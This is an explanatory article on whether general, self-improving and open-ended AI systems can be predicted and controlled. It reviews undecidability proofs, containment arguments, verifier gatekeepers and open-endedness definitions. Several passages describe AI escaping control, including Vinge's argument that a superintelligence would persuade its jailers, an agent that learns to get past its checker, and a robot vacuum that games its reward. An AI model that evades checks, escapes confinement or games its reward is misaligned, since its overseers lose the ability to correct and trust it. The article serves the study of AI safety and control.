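# Predictability and controllability of general, self-improving and open-ended AI systems

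## General, self-improving and open-ended systems: the basic ideas

An AI system is predictable to the extent that people can foresee what it will do, and controllable to the extent that they can direct, limit, correct and stop it. Engineers manage both well enough for a lift or a thermostat, which does one job, stays as its makers built it and has few possible behaviours. AI developers now build systems that work across many domains, take part in their own improvement and, in some cases, keep producing things nobody has seen before. Researchers disagree about how much of this engineering experience carries over to such systems. Some argue that full control of them is logically impossible, while others think that testing, monitoring and layered safeguards can provide enough control.

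### Three properties

A general system can do many kinds of task, including kinds that nobody specifically built it for. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the clearest example today. The same model can draft a contract, translate a poem and find a fault in a computer program. By contrast, AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Generality comes in degrees, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines two levels. It uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. Current models exceed people at many tasks and fail at others, so generality does not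 guarantee reliability at any particular task.

Self-improvement is a lasting change, made by an AI system or with its help, that makes the system or its successor more capable. A successor is either the changed version or a new system that the old one helped to build. A chatbot that rereads its answer and fixes a mistake has not improved itself in this sense, because the fix doesn't carry over to later tasks. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call this local improvement. They distinguish it from persistent adaptation, where the change carries over into later work, and from recursive development, where the system alters the procedures that generate, test or accept its future changes. Their example of persistent adaptation is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a program that revises the code organising its own work and then scores higher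 on standard tests.

Self-improvement becomes recursive when each gain adds to the ability to make the next one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a usable test. Once a system has helped build its successor, that successor must be able to make the next advance of similar size with less effort, or a bigger advance with the same resources, and this must keep happening down a line of successors. The test doesn't require a single program to rewrite itself, or people to be absent. It also separates recursive self-improvement from something often confused with it, which is progress that speeds up because more researchers, human or artificial, work in parallel, even while each new improvement takes more effort than the last.

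An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. These things, called artifacts, may be programs, designs, proofs or behaviors. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea mathematically and illustrates it with a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but learn nothing. A student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by the designs and learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand each design and never be surprised. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer, and of these three, the machine is open-ended only for the student.

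A system can also stop being open-ended. DeepMind researchers trained an agent called AdA in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, using a training process that favoured the tasks the agent could learn most from. A person following its progress would have kept seeing new skills for about a month of training, before the novelty began to level off.

Generality, self-improvement and open-endedness do not always occur together. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo's training as open-ended because the strategies it produced included winning moves that professionals would hardly ever have played. People improved by studying these strategies, but further training kept producing new ones that beat even those who had studied. AlphaGo was still a narrow system. A language model trained once on a fixed body of data is general but not open-ended, because its output would eventually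 stop surprising an observer who had fully learned that data. No human could learn all of it, so the model may still seem open-ended to a person. Self-improvement can also occur without the other two properties. Software that automatically tunes the settings of a training run can make the next model better without being general or producing anything a researcher would call new.

Hughes and colleagues concede that their verdict on language models is weaker when developers keep retraining a model on new data, or combine it with an outside check on whether its ideas are valid. Such checks are now common in mathematics, where a program can verify a proof line by line. One result that Genewein and colleagues list is a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. General systems are therefore beginning to produce some of the novelty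 that AlphaGo showed in Go. Even so, an argument about generality, self-improvement or open-endedness does not automatically apply to the other two.

### Training and distribution shift

Programmers of modern AI systems write a learning procedure that shapes the system's behaviour from examples, rather than writing the behaviour rule by rule. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain several kinds of failure. Suppose that the robot's controller contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The robot cleans thousands of practice rooms and earns a score for the dirt it collects. After each batch of runs, the learning procedure changes the parameters slightly in a direction that would have raised the score. Eventually the robot learns to steer around chair legs without any programmer having written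 a rule about chairs.

The practice rooms make up the training distribution, which is the range of situations the training examples came from and how often each occurred. Perhaps nearly every room had chairs, half had toys and one in a thousand had a sleeping cat. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the system meets later. Suppose a buyer's house has a vase on the floor. No practice room had a vase, and nothing in training distinguished fragile objects from sturdy ones, so the robot pushes the vase aside as it would a toy and breaks it. The shift can also be in the frequencies alone. In a house with nine cats, the robot spends most of its time in a situation that was too rare in training to affect its score much.

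A different failure can happen without any shift. The robot might discover that puncturing its own dust bag lets it collect the same dirt again and again. The score rewards something other than what the designers wanted, so more practice rooms of the same kind would only reinforce the behavior.

Developers can prepare a robot vacuum cleaner for vases by adding vases to the rooms where it trains. Generality, self-improvement and open-endedness each make this remedy less effective, because they make distribution shift a normal part of operation. Users give a general system tasks that its developers never listed. A self-improving system may have changed since its last test, so the results may describe an earlier version. An open-ended system routinely creates unfamiliar situations.

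### What it means to predict and to control

"Prediction" can mean several different things, as a chess program that plays far better than any human illustrates. Action prediction means foreseeing exactly what the system will do. A spectator cannot reliably predict the program's next move without running a second copy of it, because anyone who could would play as well as the program does. Outcome prediction means foreseeing the result, and the same spectator can confidently predict that the program will beat a grandmaster. From a few thousand recorded games, the spectator can also estimate frequencies, such as how often the program draws against an equal, without knowing how the next game will end. Those estimates hold only while the opponents resemble the ones in the records.

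Forecasting future abilities is a separate problem because it concerns systems that do not yet exist. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past models that relate the computing power used in training to performance. Genewein and colleagues judge these curves highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple versions break down in some cases. Even a good curve predicts only a level of performance on some measure, so developers cannot use it to predict what a model will do with an ability in a particular case.

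Control also divides into setting a system's aims, limiting what it can do, correcting it and stopping it. The chess program's owner can do all four. The aim is easy to state because the rules of chess define winning exactly, unlike the aim of cleaning a floor. The program can only output moves on a board, and its owner can retrain it or switch it off. Even with all this control, the owner cannot predict the program's next move. The grandmaster playing against it can predict the outcome but cannot change it.

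So people may still be able to control a system whose actions they cannot predict. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, treated unpredictability as a loss of control when he discussed early game-playing programs. After 10 to 20 hours of play, programs that learned checkers could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics those people had not foreseen, and Wiener concluded that the machines had escaped from fully effective control. The programmers could no longer predict the programs' actions, but they could still correct the programs. The programs played clumsily near the end of a game because they used one strategy throughout, and Wiener himself described the remedy, a separate strategy for a nearly empty board.

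Wiener's remarks on stopping machines have held up better. An off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running automatically at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Control therefore depends on oversight, the part of control that involves watching and judging what a system does. The chess program needs little oversight because its moves have no effect beyond the board. A general system with access to computers, money or laboratories has no such natural boundary, so people must build one.

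### Origins of the debate

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a 1960 article, he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. Because a fast machine leaves its users no time to reconsider, he argued, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation". His gravest example was a machine that learns from war games how to wage nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules even if the country does not survive.

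In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected this self-improvement to lead to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

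Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had passed too quickly over this proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and, soon afterwards, a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He gave two reasons why confinement would fail. First, a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly would eventually persuade them to open the door. This argument assumes that the machine wants to get out, which is much of what is in dispute. Second, rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals. This argument requires only that there are competitors and that safety rules make a machine less able.

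Work on open-endedness began in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. In Tierra, a system from 1991, small self-copying programs competed for space in a shared memory. Its designer supplied a single ancestor, and evolution produced parasites and then parasites of the parasites. Machine-learning researchers later adopted open-endedness as a way to search for new algorithms and, more ambitiously, for general intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues saw a basic tension between creativity and control in such searches, because the products are so far removed from the starting conditions that designers may be unable to foresee the effect of even a small change to those conditions. They allowed that the searches may have higher-level regularities that designers could learn to exploit.

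Part of the loop that Good described is now running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, traces a path from engineers who copied snippets of code out of a chatbot to AI agents that write and run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. An OpenAI employee cited in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) says that AI systems there largely train new experimental models, running the experiments that people direct. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a November report by the evaluation group METR, which found that abilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that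 designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that none yet existed. Genewein and colleagues use it more broadly, and hold that weak loops that still involve people are arguably at work already. Some critics see mainly the automation of coding.

### Four views and three questions

There are four competing views on what this means for prediction and control. The first is that complete prediction and control of sufficiently capable systems is mathematically impossible. The second is that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design, because a system whose products people could foresee would no longer be open-ended. The third is that the danger is self-improvement producing changes faster than people can check them. Defenders of ordinary engineering reply that safety has never required complete foresight, and that prediction and control can be good enough for their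 purpose. The disagreement is largely about whether trained behaviour holds outside the training distribution, whether safeguards survive when a system changes itself, and what role humans would keep once AI systems do most of the work of building AI.

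## The case that full prediction and control are impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can never fully predict or control an AI system more intelligent than themselves. He relies partly on his own short argument about what predicting a smarter agent requires, and partly on theorems about computer programs that go back to the 1930s. The theorems are widely accepted, but people disagree about how much they imply for the systems actually being built.

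### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines an intelligent system as unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" foresee its specific actions, even if they know its final goals. Its proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists.

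The argument works well for an unaided person under time pressure, such as the spectator who would have to play as well as the chess program to predict its every move. But in other settings, a person can predict a decision without being able to make it.

Someone with a system's code, its inputs and enough time could predict its decisions without being as intelligent as the system. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes Alan Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine", meaning that he can carry out any program by hand. A clerk could therefore work out the system's next decision exactly by following the code, even if it took a million years. An engineer could get the decisions early by running a second copy of the system on a faster computer, provided that the copy received the same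 inputs. That condition is hard to meet for a system that acts in the open world, because the engineer would have to predict the world as well. Prediction is therefore limited mainly by computation and missing information.

Some decisions are also easy to predict. A chess player in check may have only one legal move, which a beginner can predict as surely as a grandmaster. The proof rules out predicting all of a smarter system's decisions, but it does not establish how many of them people would miss, or whether those are the ones that matter for safety. People may also be able to predict something about a decision without predicting the decision itself, as when a spectator who cannot name the next chess move is still certain that it will be legal.

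Yampolskiy partly agrees, writing that unpredictability does not prevent statistical prediction from beating chance but does limit its accuracy, especially for generally intelligent systems in new domains. As a rule of thumb, he says, surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system it predicts. This leaves room for a lot of useful forecasting. A limit that applies even to a predictor with unlimited time and a full copy of the code has to come from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all.

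### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Any computer program, given its input, either finishes or runs forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for a given program and input. Running the program gives an answer only if the program stops, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

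In the 1930s Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose an infallible predictor exists as a program that always finishes. A programmer can then write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code. If the prediction is "stops", the second program loops forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. Either prediction is false, so the predictor cannot exist. A faster computer does not help, because the contradiction does not depend on speed.

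Ordinary programs that involve no self-reference can be just as hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looks for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The code is a few lines long and easy to read, but the program will perform the action only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is false. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every safety test that people could run in practice.

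Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether a program prints the word "yes" for at least one input. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, a programmer could write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then, if T finishes, prints "yes". The new program has the property exactly when T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. With small changes, the construction works for any other semantic property. It fails for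 properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend solely on the function a machine computes, and "never harms anyone" may not be one. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) points out that machines can compute the same function by different methods, and that traits such as being contained or moral may depend on the method as well as the function. He argues that Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to traits that do, so deciding them is not necessarily impossible. Such a trait may still be undecidable for another reason, and Alfonseca and colleagues have a proof about harm that does not need Rice's theorem.

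### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues generously assume that people have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Applying these strategies requires a checker, Harm(R, D), that returns TRUE if running program R on input data D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. A controller then blocks every run for which the checker returns TRUE. The checker must always finish, and it must not cause the harm itself.

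They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I and has two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. If that run finishes, carry out HarmHumans, an explicit harmful action that takes a finite time.

The first step cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when the second step begins. This gives

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

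A harm-checker that worked for all programs could therefore determine whether T halts on input I, for every T and I. No algorithm can do that, so no harm-checker works for all programs.

The proof is correct, but it does not depend on intelligence. It applies equally to spreadsheets and phone apps, because a programmer can write HaltHarm in any general programming language. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate every other program and that its input includes the state of the world. They conclude that containing it is incomputable. This inference is weaker than the theorem, because an ordinary laptop can also run any program, apart from limits of memory, and that does not make it impossible to judge the program it is running now.

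Alfonseca and colleagues nearly concede that people can be confident in today's software without such a proof. They note that nobody can prove that launching a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and are confident that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it is harder to assume anything about how a learning system will eventually behave. They may be right, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

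### All programs and the one being built

The most important reply is that Rice's theorem rules out only a general procedure, one that decides a property for every program. As Fox explains, it leaves open whether someone can decide the property for a particular program. For example, a program that prints a zero and stops clearly halts and harms nobody. Engineers can therefore set out to build a program whose safety they can demonstrate, instead of having to judge any program an opponent gives them.

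How much this helps depends on how the program was made. A programmer who writes code by hand can keep it simple enough to analyse, whereas a large neural network gets its behaviour from training, which sets billions of parameters that nobody chose individually. The network is still one particular program, so the theorems do not rule out a proof that it is safe. But its developers did not build it with such a proof in mind, and they may not know how to find one.

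Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the same theorems. They argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, that misalignment (a mismatch between a system's behaviour and human values) is therefore inevitable, and that people should keep a variety of competing agents so that no single one dominates. But undecidability does not make misalignment inevitable. Even if no general procedure can recognise every aligned system, such systems may still exist. The paper's experiments do not test whether misalignment is inevitable, but how easily language models shift their opinions in conversation. In ten ethical debates among models, with 1,029 comments in total, contrarian participants changed the stated opinions of open models more often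 than those of proprietary ones.

### Checkers that may refuse

The containment proof assumes a gatekeeper that must give a verdict on every program. A gatekeeper can avoid the contradiction by admitting only the programs it can verify as safe and refusing the rest, including any HaltHarm program whose first step it cannot analyse. Pérez-Acle cites a working example, the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe.

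He states the condition for success exactly. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A whose membership it can check, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

If O equals P, no such set exists for the rule "never perform the forbidden action". If O contains only programs of some simple, recognisable form, such a set can exist. Programs in P but outside A are safe, but the gatekeeper rejects them.

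Pérez-Acle also proved that this loss is unavoidable. For any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about the same length that the rules fail to certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The rules can never provide that certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the action.

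To estimate how often a gatekeeper would meet such cases, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs written to defeat the checker and is rare among ordinary ones. He also notes that random instructions are no guide to how deployed AI agents behave. An agent that had learned to get past its checker would be more like a program written to defeat it than a random one, so the low miss rates apply least to the agents that cause the most concern.

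Refusing to answer also limits a system's ability. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In their terms, a system is accurate if it is never wrong, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if its users assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve. Their example is a program that runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the system answers that the program always finishes, and otherwise stops at once. Giving that answer would make it false, so an accurate system never gives it, and the program stops. A person who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and know that the program stops, but the system itself has to answer "don't know".

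By this definition, failing one contrived puzzle is enough to disqualify a system from being human-level. A system that was never wrong and failed only on puzzles of this sort would be far more reliable than any that exists. The result is a real limit on perfect verifiers, but it gives little reason to expect an accurate system to fail at ordinary work.

### Machines that always halt

Designers can also restrict what they build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the feed-forward neural network, which always halts because data passes once through a fixed number of layers. If the network's input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. A tester could in principle try them all and have a second program, the judge, approve or reject each output, so whether the network is aligned with the judge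 is decidable.

Trying every input is infeasible for any realistic L, so Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing each rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. Every final output then passes. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

The difficulty returns with an agent, because it calls a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, proposes a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. People could in principle check the alignment of an agent that must halt, but halting does not guarantee that the agent is aligned.

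Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restrictions of this kind. They argued that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, suits tasks such as train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within such limits. The objection has some force against requiring very simple designs, but less against imposing a time limit, since an answer that never arrives is useless. Programmers already accept comparable restrictions. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict how people may write a program so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties of the program before it runs.

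A physical computer has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and questions about its behaviour are decidable. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states. With only 300 bits, that is more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, far too many to check one by one. Pérez-Acle proved that if programs may run for T steps, any checker that is always right must itself spend roughly T steps on some of them. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, which makes any early verdict wrong. In the worst case, an infallible checker is therefore no faster than running the program in isolation for the full period and watching it.

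Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, though checking it can be intractable. He adds that no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite configurations, and that a self-modifying system would need this guarantee because it might turn into any of them. Developers of a fixed system on known hardware do not need so broad a guarantee, but checking even one very large machine can take an impractical amount of computation.

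Verifying a neural network can take a great deal of computation even if the network always halts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results on this and related problems. Verifying even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models, the memory required for verification can grow exponentially. It is also possible to construct language models for which no efficient filter on user input can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Großmann notes that the verification results describe worst cases, and that some restricted systems may still be easy to check.

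### Irreducible processes and coarser descriptions

Some processes can be predicted without following every step. For example, a simple division shows where the second hand of a clock will point after a million seconds. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to go through every step. Unlike undecidability, which concerns an unlimited future, irreducibility affects even a forecast of the next thousand steps. Such a forecast is possible, but it takes as much work as the process itself. Yampolskiy cites irreducibility as a further reason why people cannot predict complex programs without running them.

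He also quotes a contrary result. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change at each step by a fixed rule based on the states of neighbouring cells. Even very simple rules can produce irreducible patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld left out the small-scale detail of such automata and looked for a second automaton that reproduced the large-scale behaviour. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable at this coarser level, and some even have shortcuts. Similarly, engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule.

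A coarse description of an AI system is useful only if it keeps the detail that people care about. An agent's record on similar tasks might be enough to predict whether it will finish a programming task. But whether it copies a password into a public file along the way may depend on a single action that a summary of its general performance would leave out. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that useful prediction can be possible at a coarser level even when a system is irreducible at the finest one. Researchers still have to find the right coarse description for each system, and one may not exist.

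### Vingean uncertainty

The coarse description people most often use for an intelligent agent is its goal. As a system becomes more capable, an observer may grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Arbital, a reference site that Yampolskiy quotes, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. The chess spectator's confidence that the program will win, for example, comes from knowing that the program aims to win and is good at chess, and is only as reliable as that knowledge.

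Outside a game, people may not know exactly what a system's goal is or what options it has. Yampolskiy notes that they may know the goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, and that most of the many ways to reach any goal are undesirable or unsafe. So a correct forecast that a system will reach its goal can leave out most of what matters about how it gets there. A very capable system might also use facts that people do not know. People in the tenth century could not have listed the options available to people in the twentieth, even though they had the same kind of brain.

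But greater intelligence does not make everything possible. In one example Yampolskiy reports, no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Forecasting what a system cannot do requires no knowledge of its plans, but such forecasts are only as good as people's knowledge of the domain, which is far better for chemistry than for human psychology. Like people, an AI system that designs a successor smarter than itself must approve the design without foreseeing every action the successor will take.

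### From unpredictability to uncontrollability

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He observes that nobody has shown this problem to be solvable, although computer scientists normally establish that a problem can be solved before working on a solution. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, because a solution for it would also cover the easier cases. He concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

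Focusing on the worst case is sensible when looking for a solution but less useful in an impossibility argument, because failure in the hardest case does not imply failure in easier ones. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. To apply his conclusion more widely, he adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but this is a forecast about what people will build, and no theorem supports it. He also quotes a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

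The theorems support the first half of his conclusion. No procedure can certify every safe program and reject every harmful one, so a universal checker cannot provide complete safety. The theorems do not determine whether people could build one particular capable system, with a limited running time and a gatekeeper that refuses what it cannot verify, and be nearly certain that it is safe. The second half, that anything short of certainty is too little, is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. That judgement requires an estimate of the remaining risk, which computability theory does not provide.

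## The case that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design

Some researchers who want to build open-ended systems make an argument for unpredictability that applies only to those systems, unlike the undecidability theorems, which also apply to ordinary software such as spreadsheets. Hughes and colleagues believe that an AI system cannot become superhuman across many fields without open-endedness, because discovery takes continual experiment and a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach it. They also describe such systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can make an open-ended search safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that existing safety methods are unlikely to cope with open-ended AI, and that researchers should deal with its risks before large-scale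 deployment. All three groups think that open-endedness creates safety problems beyond those of other AI systems.

### Novelty and learnability

The definition by Hughes and colleagues involves a system that produces one artifact after another and an observer who tries to predict them. A loss measures how badly each prediction missed. Let L(t, T) be the expected loss on artifact number T for an observer who has seen only the first t artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T such that

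L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

For an observer who stopped learning at time t, something harder to predict always lies ahead. The system is learnable if, for all t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A system is learnable for an observer if a longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. It is open-ended for that observer if it is also novel.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows pure random noise. A viewer can never predict a single frame but soon learns how often each brightness occurs. From then on, every later frame has the same expected loss, so the television is random but not novel. The second also shows noise, but someone keeps switching it to a new and arbitrary kind. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier kinds don't help the viewer predict the next one, so this television is not learnable.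 A productive research field comes closer to meeting both conditions. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work makes the later work less surprising.

An observer's prediction loss can depend heavily on whether the observer keeps learning. Suppose, for example, that L(t, T) = T − t, so the loss is the number of steps from the last artifact the observer studied to the one being predicted.

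| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 1 |

An observer who stops learning after three artifacts stays in the top row, where the loss climbs from 1 to 4. An observer who studies each artifact as it arrives moves down one row at a time and has a loss of 1 on every new artifact. The last column shows learnability, because the loss on artifact 7 falls as the observer sees more of the earlier artifacts.

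Proving that a system is open-ended would not show that people who keep watching it will find it hard to predict, because the definition doesn't determine how their loss changes over time. Let L(t, T) be the loss of an observer who has watched the system until time t and predicts its output at time T. Both of the following loss functions meet the definition. If L(t, T) = 2T − t, the loss of an observer who keeps up grows without limit. If L(t, T) = (1 − 2ᵗ⁻ᵀ)/(t + 1), that observer's loss shrinks towards zero, and even an observer who stopped learning at time t has a loss that keeps rising but never reaches 1/(t + 1).

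The observer also chooses what the loss measures. A student who reads papers for their methods can safely ignore an unusual font. But if a safety team's loss leaves out some harmful feature of the artifacts, the team could find the system predictable and still miss the harm.

A system can also be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* and propose measuring useful information instead. In their setting, an agent chooses actions in an unfamiliar environment and receives rewards. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to earn that reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising this quantity at a steady rate. An environment with a fixed set of n actions is never open-ended,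 because picking the best action takes at most log n units of information, however long the agent continues. Zhu and Van Roy also constructed an open-ended environment with infinitely many options, most of which lower the agent's score. The agent may switch on any finite number of them, so there are always more good ones to find.

*TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with populations of language-model agents, supports the objection. The agents left artifacts for one another, and the experimenters scored the artifacts' complexity on a combined scale. Artifacts scored 0.73 in the "Creative" condition, where a modest share were highly novel, but only 0.63 and 0.60 in two conditions with high rates of novelty. The extra novelty was mostly noise that later artifacts did not build on, so developers who want early warning of dangerous abilities would learn little from measuring novelty alone.

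### From novelty to danger

Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness to argue that open-ended systems are risky. Their example is a system that produces a long series of scientific discoveries. Novelty guarantees that some later discoveries will be harder for today's observer to predict than the next few. Some of them might help people make dangerous biological agents, and nobody can tell today which ones. Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable, which limits people's ability to anticipate harm.

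One step in their mathematics fails. They assume a loss that is lower when the observer gave the artifact a higher probability, and infer that if the expected loss rises, the expected probability must fall. This is true of single predictions but not of averages. Take log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. If p is always 0.5 for an early artifact, the expected loss is 0.69. Suppose that for a later artifact p is 0.99 four times in five and 0.01 otherwise. Then

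- expected loss = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61 ≈ 0.93
- expected probability = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.79

Both numbers are higher for the later artifact than for the early one. The later artifact is harder to predict by the first measure but easier to predict by the second.

The claim still holds for losses, because novelty is defined in terms of them. Log loss is probably the better measure for safety because it gives great weight to the one case in five where the observer is confidently wrong, which is hard to see in the average probability.

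A bigger weakness is that novelty concerns an observer who has stopped learning. Hughes and colleagues compare it to "potential surprise", an idea from economics that describes how surprised a person would be by a future event if they still saw the world as they do today. Anyone who has to make a lasting decision now is in this position. For example, a regulator who approves a system once, on the basis of its first hundred artifacts, can't use anything learned after t = 100. The argument therefore works well against one-time approval but is much weaker against continued monitoring, since learnability guarantees that each artifact observers study will help them predict later ones.

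Observing a system also has a limit, because an observer can learn from an artifact only once it exists. If artifact 6 is a workable recipe for a pathogen, studying it makes artifact 7 easier to predict but does little to reduce the danger from artifact 6. This delay matters less for a design that somebody reviews before it is used than for an action that has already changed something. Hughes and colleagues therefore think the danger is greater when an open-ended system acts immediately on its surroundings.

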